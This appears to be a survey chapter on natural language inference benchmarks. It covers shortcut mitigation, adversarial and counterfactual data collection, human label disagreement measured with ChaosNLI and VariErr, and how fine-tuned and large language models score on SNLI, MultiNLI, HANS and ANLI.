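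*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also does without labels for the biased pairs. It trains BERT alongside auxiliary classifiers that pick out pairs with clues, and reports HANS scores separately for each heuristic and each correct answer:

| HANS heuristic | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 99.5% → 88.4% | 52.4% → 83.7% |
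| Subsequence | 99.2% → 96.6% | 10.0% → 26.4% |
| Constituent | 99.4% → 95.5% | 17.8% → 45.2% |

These gains are too large to be luck, since all three scores on non-entailed pairs are well above the best of the 100 ordinary BERT runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen. The loss on entailed pairs is 11 points for lexical overlap, though the paper calls the loss small, so part of the improvement comes from the model answering "not entailed" more often. For the other two heuristics, the model still labels more than half of the non-entailed pairs as entailed.

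### Filtering out predictable pairs

Adversarial filtering removes examples that simple classifiers solve too reliably, whatever the reason. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied an algorithm of this kind called AFLite, which researchers later also ran on MedNLI. For SNLI it works like this:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the training pairs and set those pairs aside.
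2. Use this RoBERTa to turn every remaining pair into a vector.
3. Split the pairs at random into two parts, train a simple linear classifier on the vectors in one part, and have it predict the labels in the other. Repeat this many times with new splits.
4. Give each pair a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct. A pair that classifiers got right 19 times out of 20 scores 0.95.
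5. Delete a fixed number of the highest-scoring pairs, as long as their scores are above a threshold.
6. Return to step 3 with the pairs that are left, and stop when too few pass the threshold or the corpus reaches its target size.

Repeating the deletion makes the remaining pairs harder. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the pairs left after the full procedure, compared with 72.1% after a single pass with one model that removed the same number of pairs.

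In the table below, the filtered column uses filtered pairs for both training and testing. The human figures come from the five labels that each SNLI development pair already had.

| | All of SNLI (550,000 pairs) | Random 92,000 pairs | Filtered 92,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
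| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

AFLite clearly weakened the clues in the hypotheses, though 48.5% is still well above the third that guessing would give. The 30-point drop for whole pairs is harder to interpret. Human accuracy also fell by ten points, so the filter kept a larger share of pairs on which people disagree. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may also delete pairs that are simply easy. The drop also depends on which model is used for filtering. RoBERTa scored 78.9% when the vectors came from ESIM, 71.4% when they came from BERT and 62.6% when they came from RoBERTa itself. Some of that difference arises because filtering with the stronger models deletes more pairs, but removing the pairs that one model gets right also naturally makes the test hardest for that model.

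Tests built without AFLite provide better evidence. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 182,000 pairs left after milder filtering and tested it on the non-entailed half of HANS. Its accuracy was higher than after training on all of SNLI: 94.1% versus 88.4% for lexical overlap, 46.3% versus 28.2% for subsequences, and 38.5% versus 21.7% for constituents. Training on a random sample of the same size gave worse results than either. Since this test omits the entailed pairs, it can't show whether RoBERTa had also begun to reject valid inferences. On a broader set of diagnostic pairs and on the stress tests, filtering changed most scores by less than three points, sometimes for the worse.

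### Paying people to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) added a model to the writing process. For its corpus, ANLI, a worker sees a premise, usually a short paragraph, and a target label. The worker writes a hypothesis to fit that label and immediately sees the model's probability for each label. If the model predicts the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it predicts a different label, two other people check the pair, and a third breaks a tie. Workers earn a bonus for each hypothesis that the model gets wrong and that passes the check.

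One premise explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the premise, but the model labeled it an entailment.

The development and test sets contain only verified pairs that fooled the model, while the training set also includes pairs it got right. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new pairs and had workers try to fool it. The first target was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second and third were groups of RoBERTa models, and the program picked one model from the group at random for each attempt. Their training data also included FEVER, a fact-checking corpus, and the pairs from earlier rounds.

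| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Test accuracy of the model under attack | 0.0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds and the older corpora | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
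| The same, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

The falling success rate after the first round suggests that the models became harder to fool. The last row is more troubling, because it shows that ANLI has clues of its own. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scores between 29% and 33% on these tests, no better than guessing, so ANLI did remove the old clues. But when the training data includes ANLI's hypotheses, such a model scores well above a third, and in rounds 2 and 3 the full RoBERTa beat it by less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are too difficult for the best models of the time. That may be true, but then the original scores of 40% to 50% were little evidence of inference.

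Part of the difficulty is factual rather than linguistic. A linguist examined 500 development pairs from each round and marked an average of 58% as requiring outside knowledge or additional facts.

Adding ANLI to the training data corrected some of RoBERTa's weaknesses but not others. Its score rose from 62% to 81% on the numerical stress test and from about 82% to 86% on matched antonym pairs, with almost no change on SNLI or MultiNLI. Scores on the hard SNLI pairs and on the negation and word overlap tests changed by less than a point. The numerical gain should be treated with some caution because that test also contains a shortcut.

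Nie and colleagues defend adversarial collection mainly as a way to keep tests useful. Models had caught up with several fixed tests within a year or two, but researchers can always collect another round against the latest model, which makes the test what Nie and colleagues call a "moving target". Samuel Bowman and George Dahl object in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that such a test guarantees low scores for current models without measuring the ability people care about. Workers concentrate on whatever the target model does badly, so the test loses the ordinary inferences that the model already handles, which a system that understands language also needs.

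ANLI's own results support part of this objection. RoBERTa scores about 91% on MultiNLI and BERT 86%. On round 2, which targeted RoBERTa, the targeted model scored 19.3%, while BERT, trained on similar data, scored 32.6%. On round 3 the scores were 20.4% and 33.4%. On round 1, which targeted BERT, BERT scored zero and a RoBERTa trained on the same two corpora scored 47.6%. The model that the workers attacked scored lower in each round. Training on all the rounds narrows these differences but doesn't remove them. XLNet, another transformer, then beats RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3 despite doing worse on MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues suggest using a more varied group of models as targets. That would reduce the skew towards one model, but it wouldn't bring back the inferences that all the models find easy.

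### Editing pairs and changing the writers' task

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had workers break the link between clues and labels by changing one sentence of an SNLI pair just enough to make a different label correct. For each of the two other labels, workers made one new pair by editing the hypothesis and another by editing the premise, so each original pair led to four new ones. For example, one premise describes an older man with glasses raising his eyebrows, and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", is a contradiction. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. Three other workers checked each new pair. The training set has 6,664 edited pairs, and the team paid 65 cents for each revision.

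Editing made the hypothesis alone a poor guide to the label. A hypothesis-only LSTM trained on the original hypotheses labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly, but one trained on the original and edited hypotheses together did hardly better than guessing. This is expected because when workers edit a premise to fit a new label, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so its words can't determine the label.

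Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on these pairs helps models generalize, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: about 8,300 original and edited pairs combined, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, the model trained on the combined set did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. On the negation stress test, it did worse than both. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negative words and contradiction.

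They also suggest that the edited pairs help so little because they are less varied. Workers changed as few words as possible, so the set has only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as ordinary SNLI data of the same size. If an edit takes as long as writing a new hypothesis, writing ordinary pairs is a better use of workers' time for training data. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited pairs for testing, where changing one detail at a time is an advantage.

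In *Collecting Entailment Data for Pretraining* (2020), Bowman and three Google researchers tried four new sets of instructions for writers. They collected 8,500 training pairs with each, plus a standard set with instructions like MultiNLI's. In one version, writers worked from whole paragraphs. In two others, they edited a text box that already contained the premise or a similar sentence. In the fourth, they saw two similar premises and wrote hypotheses that distinguished them. All four versions reduced the clues in the hypotheses, and the pre-filled text boxes reduced them most. But the researchers wanted data that would prepare a model for other language tasks, and on those tasks none of the new sets beat the standard one.

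To build WANLI, a corpus released in 2022, Alisa Liu and colleagues first selected MultiNLI pairs on which a model's predictions kept changing during training. They gave GPT-3 small groups of similar pairs from this selection and had it write new ones in the same pattern. An automatic filter removed the less promising pairs, and people then revised the rest where necessary and chose the labels, which left about 108,000 pairs. A model trained on them scored 11 points higher on HANS and 9 points higher on ANLI than one trained on MultiNLI, which is four times larger.

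WANLI may have avoided the extreme clues that Proebsting and Poliak later found in GPT-4's hypotheses because people chose each label after seeing the finished pair. GPT-4 had written each of its hypotheses to fit a given label. Starting from difficult pairs probably helped WANLI too, and the comparison with MultiNLI doesn't separate the two effects.

Recent repair work also uses language models to write the new data. Román Jaimes (2025) used one to produce edited SNLI pairs for training, which avoids paying people for each edit. The objection about variety still applies, since a small edit adds few new words whether a person or a model makes it.

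*Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) restricts the model instead, by limiting its neural network to comparing short statements. The system translates each sentence into a logical formula made of these statements. The network then links statements in the hypothesis to statements in the premise, and a logic program works out the label. If the premise is "dog runs and cat sleeps" and the hypothesis is "dog moves", the network should link "dog runs" to "dog moves" as an entailment, and the program then returns "entailment". Without a link, it returns "neutral".

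Training the network to make these links raised accuracy on SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK by 11 to 27 points over an ordinary sentence-level NLI model used for the same job. Feng and Bikakis present this as a gain in accuracy, not as a way to remove shortcuts. The design makes it harder to predict a label from the hypothesis alone, because most labels other than neutral require a link to the premise. But the network learns its links from the labels of whole SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, so it could still learn that "man sleeps" contradicts almost anything.

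## Pairs on which people disagree

For some pairs, careful readers choose different labels and can defend their choices, but every score so far was calculated as if each pair had one correct label. The table gives six examples, with shortened premises and the number of people out of 100 who chose each label. The labels come from ChaosNLI, a corpus that Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*.

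| Premise (shortened) | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahangir's wife, Nur Jahan, built this for her father, who was Mughal Prime Minister. | Nur Jahan's husband Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. | 24 | 45 | 31 |
| The speaker calls something absurd, and Sir James nods again. | Sir James thinks it's absurd. | 63 | 35 | 2 |
| At sunrise, someone glides with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 50 | 50 | 0 |
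| You could annex Cuba, but they wouldn't like it. | Annexing Cuba is a great idea. | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| The park dates from 1935 and got Corbett's name after Indian independence. | The park used to be named after Corbett. | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| 58% of Columbia/HCA's hospital beds lie empty. | 58% of Columbia/HCA's beds are empty, said the report. | 97 | 3 | 0 |

The label for the Nur Jahan pair depends on whether both sentences refer to the same Prime Minister. If they do, the hypothesis is false, but her husband could have held the office at another time, which would make the pair neutral. The 24 people who chose entailment probably misread the premise.

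The label for the Sir James pair depends on how sure a reader must be before calling something definitely correct. A nod usually signals agreement, but he could have nodded out of politeness. A single word can also cause disagreement. In another MultiNLI pair, a place that seems to be a stadium squeezed in about 40,000 people, and the hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people". Three of the original five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. The label depends on what counts as "many" for a stadium.

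To label the Cuba pair, readers must decide whether the Cubans' dislike of annexation makes it a bad idea. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found this pair among a large language model's "errors", though 31 of the 100 people had given the same answer as the model.

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) looked for causes of annotator disagreement in 400 ChaosNLI pairs from MultiNLI and found at least one in all but 11. In 29% of the other 389 pairs, the only cause was an inference that was likely but not certain. The only cause was word meaning in 17% and unclear reference in 12%.

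They also point out that the same split in votes can arise in two ways. Everyone may think it fairly likely that Sir James agrees, with some people rounding up to entailment and others down to neutral. In the Nur Jahan pair, each person may be quite certain of their answer but interpret the sentences differently. We can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone.

Near-unanimous agreement also does not mean that a hypothesis strictly follows from its premise. The hypothesis about hospital beds adds a report that the premise does not mention, but 97 people overlooked the addition. Only 7 people overlooked the added detail "all year round" in a pair about hiring windsurfing equipment.

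### More raters and more context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is just random error. They took 100 pairs from each of five corpora, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", using the middle for hypotheses that might or might not be true. After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They also adjusted for differences in how people used the slider.

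If people disagree only through random error, their ratings for a pair should form a bell curve around one value. If they interpret the pair in two different ways, the ratings should form two clusters. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings.

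A single curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, however, the model that allowed several curves found another cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, this one usually predicted the unseen ratings better, so the extra clusters weren't an accident of which people had been asked. In one disputed pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

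Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences leave too much out, and found that raters disagreed more when given more context. They took sentences from Wikipedia as premises and made hypotheses by replacing one word. Some raters saw only the original and replacement words, some saw both sentences, and some saw the premise in its full paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 with the words alone, 0.41 with the sentences, and 0.56 with the full paragraph.

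Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could increase random error. A better measure is how much the extra curves improved the predictions, since random error shouldn't create separate clusters. That improvement was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs, so using a paragraph instead of a sentence made no clear difference. The researchers call this experiment exploratory, and context could still help with some pairs. For example, a list of Mughal Prime Ministers would presumably settle the Nur Jahan pair.

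Disagreement that recurs when more people are asked can still include mistakes, because many people can misread a sentence in the same way. The 24 votes for entailment in the Nur Jahan pair suggest such a shared misreading.

### ChaosNLI's hundred labels

Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, 464,500 in total. The items include 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. These pairs all come from the development sets, and exactly three of the five original labels agreed on each. The other 1,532 items come from αNLI, a related task in which people choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events.

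The researchers tested workers on pairs that nearly everyone labels the same way, because the usual check, agreement with other workers, would have removed the disagreement under study. Workers had to label five of these pairs correctly before starting, and about one in ten later pairs was also a test. The researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the tests fell below 75%.

The new majority label often differed from the original gold label. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

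To estimate human performance, the researchers had a second group label 200 pairs from each part, collecting 100 labels per pair. The table compares that group's majority labels with RoBERTa-large, which the researchers had trained on the single labels of SNLI and MultiNLI.

| | SNLI part | MultiNLI part |
|---|---|---|
| New majority differs from old gold label | 25% | 32% |
| RoBERTa matches old gold label | 74.9% | 67.4% |
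| Second group matches old gold label | 77.5% | 66% |
| RoBERTa matches new majority | 78.7% | 63.5% |
| Second group matches new majority | 94% | 86% |

Entropy measures how widely the labels for a pair are spread. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose label i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees, 1 bit for an even split between two labels, and about 1.58 bits for an even split among three. The hospital pair has an entropy of 0.19, the Sir James pair 1.06 and the Nur Jahan pair 1.54.

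Nie and colleagues sorted the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs by the entropy of their labels and divided them into groups of roughly equal size. The models they tested, including BERT and RoBERTa, were about 90% accurate on the group with the most agreement and about 50% accurate on the group with the least. The researchers conclude that on the most disputed pairs, a model can do little more than guess the majority opinion. But their second group of annotators matched the new majority on 86% to 94% of its sample, so most of these majorities are stable enough to predict.

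### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Accuracy counts only the top answer. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares all of a model's probabilities with the human label distribution, which is the share of people who chose each label. If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no label in common. Suppose 70% of people choose entailment and 30% neutral, while a model gives those labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

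1. The average of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) is (0.8, 0.2, 0).
2. The sum for people is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2), or about 0.041.
3. The sum for the model is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2), or about 0.053.
4. The divergence is half of 0.041 + 0.053, or about 0.047 bits.

Many papers instead report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.22 here. Both measures are often abbreviated to JSD. Nie and colleagues report the distance and appear to use natural logarithms, which would make it 0.18 in this example.

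RoBERTa's average distance from the human labels was 0.22 on the SNLI part and 0.31 on the MultiNLI part, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for the second group of people. Giving every label a probability of one third would score 0.38 on SNLI and 0.30 on MultiNLI, so RoBERTa did slightly worse than this baseline on MultiNLI.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their measure a divergence, and the size of their figures is consistent with that. Their language models score about 0.08 on the MultiNLI part, but the figure to compare with the human distance of 0.07 is the square root, 0.28. Madaan and colleagues also use the word "divergence" but compare their results directly with ChaosNLI's distances.

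### Separating mistakes from valid differences

ChaosNLI's votes include both careless answers and defensible ones. To separate them, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators with training in computational linguistics label 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs. The annotators could choose more than one label for a pair and gave a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own reason.

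In one pair, the premise says that people made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The hypothesis says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment but later rejected the reason for it, so the entailment label is an error.

A second pair shows a weakness in the definition. The premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5". One annotator chose contradiction because the premise gives a price in cents, then changed their mind. Under the definition, contradiction is therefore an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

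The annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. After the errors were removed, the pairs still had 1.5 labels each on average, so mistakes explain only part of the disagreement. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and it reached 0.69 when labels were instead kept only if at least two other annotators approved them. Dropping rejected labels can be expected to raise agreement somewhat. ChaosNLI's pairs were chosen for their low agreement, so the average of 1.5 labels doesn't apply to MultiNLI as a whole.

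Rarity is not a reliable sign that a label is wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few ChaosNLI workers had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 rarest were errors. The top 100 included 47 errors when the labels were ranked by the other annotators' judgments, and 46 when they were ranked by GPT-4's ratings of the written reasons.

### Training and testing on the spread of labels

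A model can learn from a soft label, which gives the share of people who chose each answer, instead of from the majority label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a simple alternative that draws one label for each pair at random, in proportion to people's answers, on every pass through the training data. If 70% of people chose entailment and 30% neutral, the model is trained towards entailment in about 70% of the passes, whereas majority-label training would use entailment every time. The average correction is the same as with the soft label.

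In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how majority labels can affect a model's probabilities. They had a 7-billion-parameter language model state a probability for each label, and rewarded it in training either for favouring the majority label or for matching the distribution of human labels.

| Training | Distance from people on ChaosNLI | Accuracy on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
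| None for this task | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Human distribution | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from people's, while training on the distribution of people's labels improved both accuracy and the match with people's probabilities. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) also reports that changing how a small reasoning model learns from ChaosNLI's distributions improved both measures, raising accuracy by about six points.

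Longer reasoning doesn't seem to replace such training. Chen and colleagues gave seven reasoning models one another's written reasoning. On MultiNLI pairs, the choice of reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence. Most of the variation in divergence depended on which model read the text.

Competitions have also begun to score systems on how well they predict disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which systems predicted either the share of VariErr's annotators who chose each label or the choices of each annotator. But the organisers used the labels from VariErr's first round, so systems gained credit for predicting labels that annotators had chosen but later rejected.

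### One gold label or several

The case for a single gold label is that people make mistakes, voting removes many of them, and users often need a decision. A fact-checking system must either flag a claim or leave it alone. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results offer some support, since one value adequately summarised the ratings for most pairs. Clearer instructions could also remove some disagreement, for example by stating when two descriptions refer to the same person.

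The opposing view is that a majority vote discards valid answers along with mistakes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that majority voting forces models to express false confidence about ambiguous cases. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) goes further and argues that systems should model the competing interpretations as part of the task.

VariErr's evidence favours the second view for disputed pairs, but it also suggests that not every vote is informative. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a similar idea to VariErr's data, using a statistical model to separate the difficulty of each pair from consistent differences between annotators.

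Disagreement also limits the accuracy any system can reach. Suppose 60% of people would choose entailment for a pair and 40% neutral. A majority vote among five randomly chosen people would produce entailment about 68% of the time, so even the best possible system would average about 68% on such pairs. With an 80–20 split, the limit is about 94%.

The highest score a model can reach depends on which labels count as correct. On ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa matched the old gold labels about as often as the second group of 100 people did, which suggests that better understanding would hardly have raised its score. When scored against the new majority labels, RoBERTa was more than 20 points behind those people.

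Most pairs in the full development sets are less disputed. The new majority labels differ from the gold labels for 3.8% of all SNLI development pairs and 5.1% of MultiNLI's matched ones. If the remaining gold labels match the majority opinion, a system that always gave that opinion would score about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MultiNLI.

In SNLI, 89% of individual labels match the gold label, which is decided by a vote of five people. A system can score higher than 89% because it can predict that vote better than one person does. RoBERTa reaches 92.6%, but one of the five votes is the label the hypothesis writer was asked for, and some of RoBERTa's advantage may come from clues to that label in the hypothesis.

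## How large language models do on the general corpora

In 2018, MultiNLI became part of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English tasks with a public leaderboard. To set a human baseline, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman gave crowd workers brief training, asked them to label a sample of the test pairs, and took the majority answer. This answer agreed with the gold label for 92.0% of matched pairs and 92.8% of mismatched pairs. Fine-tuned transformers soon came close: BERT scored about 86% in 2018, RoBERTa between 90% and 91% in 2019, and DeBERTa just over 91% in 2020.

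SNLI scores rose in a similar way. Ignatev and colleagues list 90.8% for RoBERTa and a best result of 94.7%, from a 2024 system based on the language model T5, trained further on synthetic data. A system that always gave the majority opinion would score about 96%, so scores on SNLI have little room left to improve.

Developers of large language models then mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. According to Madaan and colleagues, the 2020 GPT-3 paper is the only major release report to include an NLI benchmark, and the model's scores on ANLI were low. Developers don't seem to have given a reason, but they probably saw little point in listing a corpus on which much smaller models had nearly reached the human baseline, or one on which their own models did badly.

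### Six base models from 2023 and 2024

Madaan and colleagues tested whether NLI corpora could still distinguish strong language models from weak ones. They used three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three models from Mistral (Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B). All six were base models, which are trained to continue text but haven't had the further training in following instructions that chat assistants get.

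The five tests were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, αNLI and the third round of ANLI, in which writers tried to fool RoBERTa. Each prompt contained a pair and a set of lettered answers, and the researchers took the letter the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. A single example raised their scores sharply, examples beyond the third or fourth added little, and the gains stopped at around ten. Much of the jump probably came from showing how the task uses the label "neutral", which a base model can't infer without an example. αNLI only requires picking the better of two explanations, so an example provides less new information.

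When given examples, the best models scored 80% to 90% on some of the tests. No model exceeded 70% on ANLI, though the larger ones did far better than a fine-tuned BERT. Across the three Llama models, scores rose with size on every test except αNLI, where they levelled off at about 85%.

The researchers also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, testing them during training. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI and αNLI after 250 billion tokens and outperformed BERT after 500 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model never scored above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. The released Llama 3.1 8B does better, so small models may learn the task only late in a long training run.

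### Whether the models had seen the tests

SNLI and MultiNLI have been on the web for years, so a language model may have read the test pairs during training. To look for this contamination, Madaan and colleagues did the following:

1. For each test pair, they measured the share of its tokens that belong to a run of eight tokens also found in the training data.
2. They marked a pair as contaminated if that share exceeded a threshold.
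3. They compared the model's accuracy on the whole test with its accuracy on the unmarked pairs, and repeated this for many thresholds.

A model that had memorised answers should score higher on the whole test than on the pairs that don't overlap with its training data. The two scores were almost the same for SNLI, MultiNLI and αNLI, although large parts of these corpora overlapped with the training data. The overlap probably comes from the premises, which the corpus builders took from public text. HANS, which a program generated from templates, hardly overlapped. Nearly every ANLI pair shared at least one run of eight tokens with the training data, so too few pairs without overlap remained for a stable comparison.

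The researchers conclude that contamination doesn't explain the high scores. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds because they checked only the two models they had trained themselves, not the six released ones. The smaller of the two scored at chance on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS, so only the larger one could show whether contamination had inflated scores on those corpora. Outside researchers can't repeat the check on a model such as GPT-4o because OpenAI hasn't published its training data.

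### The errors that remain

Madaan and colleagues then read 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama had got wrong and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. In one pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign "the best". The gold label is neutral, presumably because there may have been a third campaign. Llama answered entailment, and so did 66 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI.

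Some of Llama's correct answers are equally doubtful. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it", Llama chose the gold label, contradiction, but 48 of the 100 people who labeled the pair chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction.

The 40 errors suggest that the largest Llama had few plain mistakes left on MultiNLI. But the researchers judged the ambiguity themselves and don't report doing the same for 40 correct answers, so we can't tell how much more ambiguous the errors were than the rest of the corpus. The examples they print also have ChaosNLI labels. If most of the 40 were ChaosNLI pairs, they would be ambiguous almost by definition, because ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which the original annotators disagreed.

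Across all the ChaosNLI pairs, the largest Llama agreed with the majority of the 100 people on 69.7% of the MultiNLI pairs and 67.3% of the SNLI pairs. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, had scored 63.5% and 78.7%. RoBERTa's 11-point lead on SNLI probably comes from fine-tuning on half a million pairs, which taught it SNLI's conventions, such as treating both sentences as captions for one photo. A few examples in a prompt can't teach those conventions nearly as well.

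The models' probabilities for the three labels were closer to people's than BERT's had been, and larger models were closer than smaller ones. Even so, every model was much further from the human label distribution than a second group of people was. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) finds that pooling several models' answers can produce a spread of labels similar to the human one. But the models disagree on different pairs and in different ways from people, so a similar spread doesn't make them a substitute for human annotators.

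### Instruction-trained and reasoning models

The 70% limit on ANLI applied to base models from 2023 and 2024. Instruction training alone can greatly change an NLI score. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scored 54.5% on SNLI, while the instruction-trained version scored 90.8% with the same prompt. The base version had scored 83.3% on a corpus of mathematical statements, so it could draw many inferences, and its low SNLI score may largely reflect trouble with the labels.

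Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested GPT-4o, an instruction-trained model from 2024, without giving it any solved examples. It scored 91% on MultiNLI's matched development set, about the same as a fine-tuned DeBERTa. On HANS it scored 82%, higher than a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI (52%) and the crowd workers (76%), but lower than the linguists (97%).

In the same study, Min and colleagues added to each prompt an Abstract Meaning Representation, a text diagram of who does what to whom. GPT-4o's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "not entailed" more often without understanding the sentences any better. This helps on HANS, where models tend to answer "entailed" too often, but hurts on ordinary pairs. A HANS score is therefore hard to interpret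 without separate figures for the entailed and non-entailed pairs.

In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six instruction-trained models on the third round of ANLI, first without solved examples and then with as many as would fit into 4,000 tokens or less. They report macro F1, which is usually close to accuracy when the labels are about equally common.

| Model | Year of release | No examples | Best result with examples |
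|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 2025 | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2025 | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 46.5 | 51.9 |

Examples help these models by only two to seven points, far less than they helped the base models. Perez and colleagues tested whether many short examples work better than a few long ones when the total number of tokens is fixed. Short examples did clearly better on one question-answering test. On ANLI, one of the two groups of shorter examples gave the best result for five of the six models, but often by a small margin. Phi-4 scored 63.9 with six examples of the shortest kind and 63.3 with seventeen of the longest.

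The right-hand column somewhat overstates performance because it gives the best of many combinations of length and number. The researchers also kept the order of the examples fixed. Earlier studies they cite found that order can affect scores considerably, so a different order might have changed which length scored best.

All six are open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the six models' scores do not show the best result now possible on ANLI.

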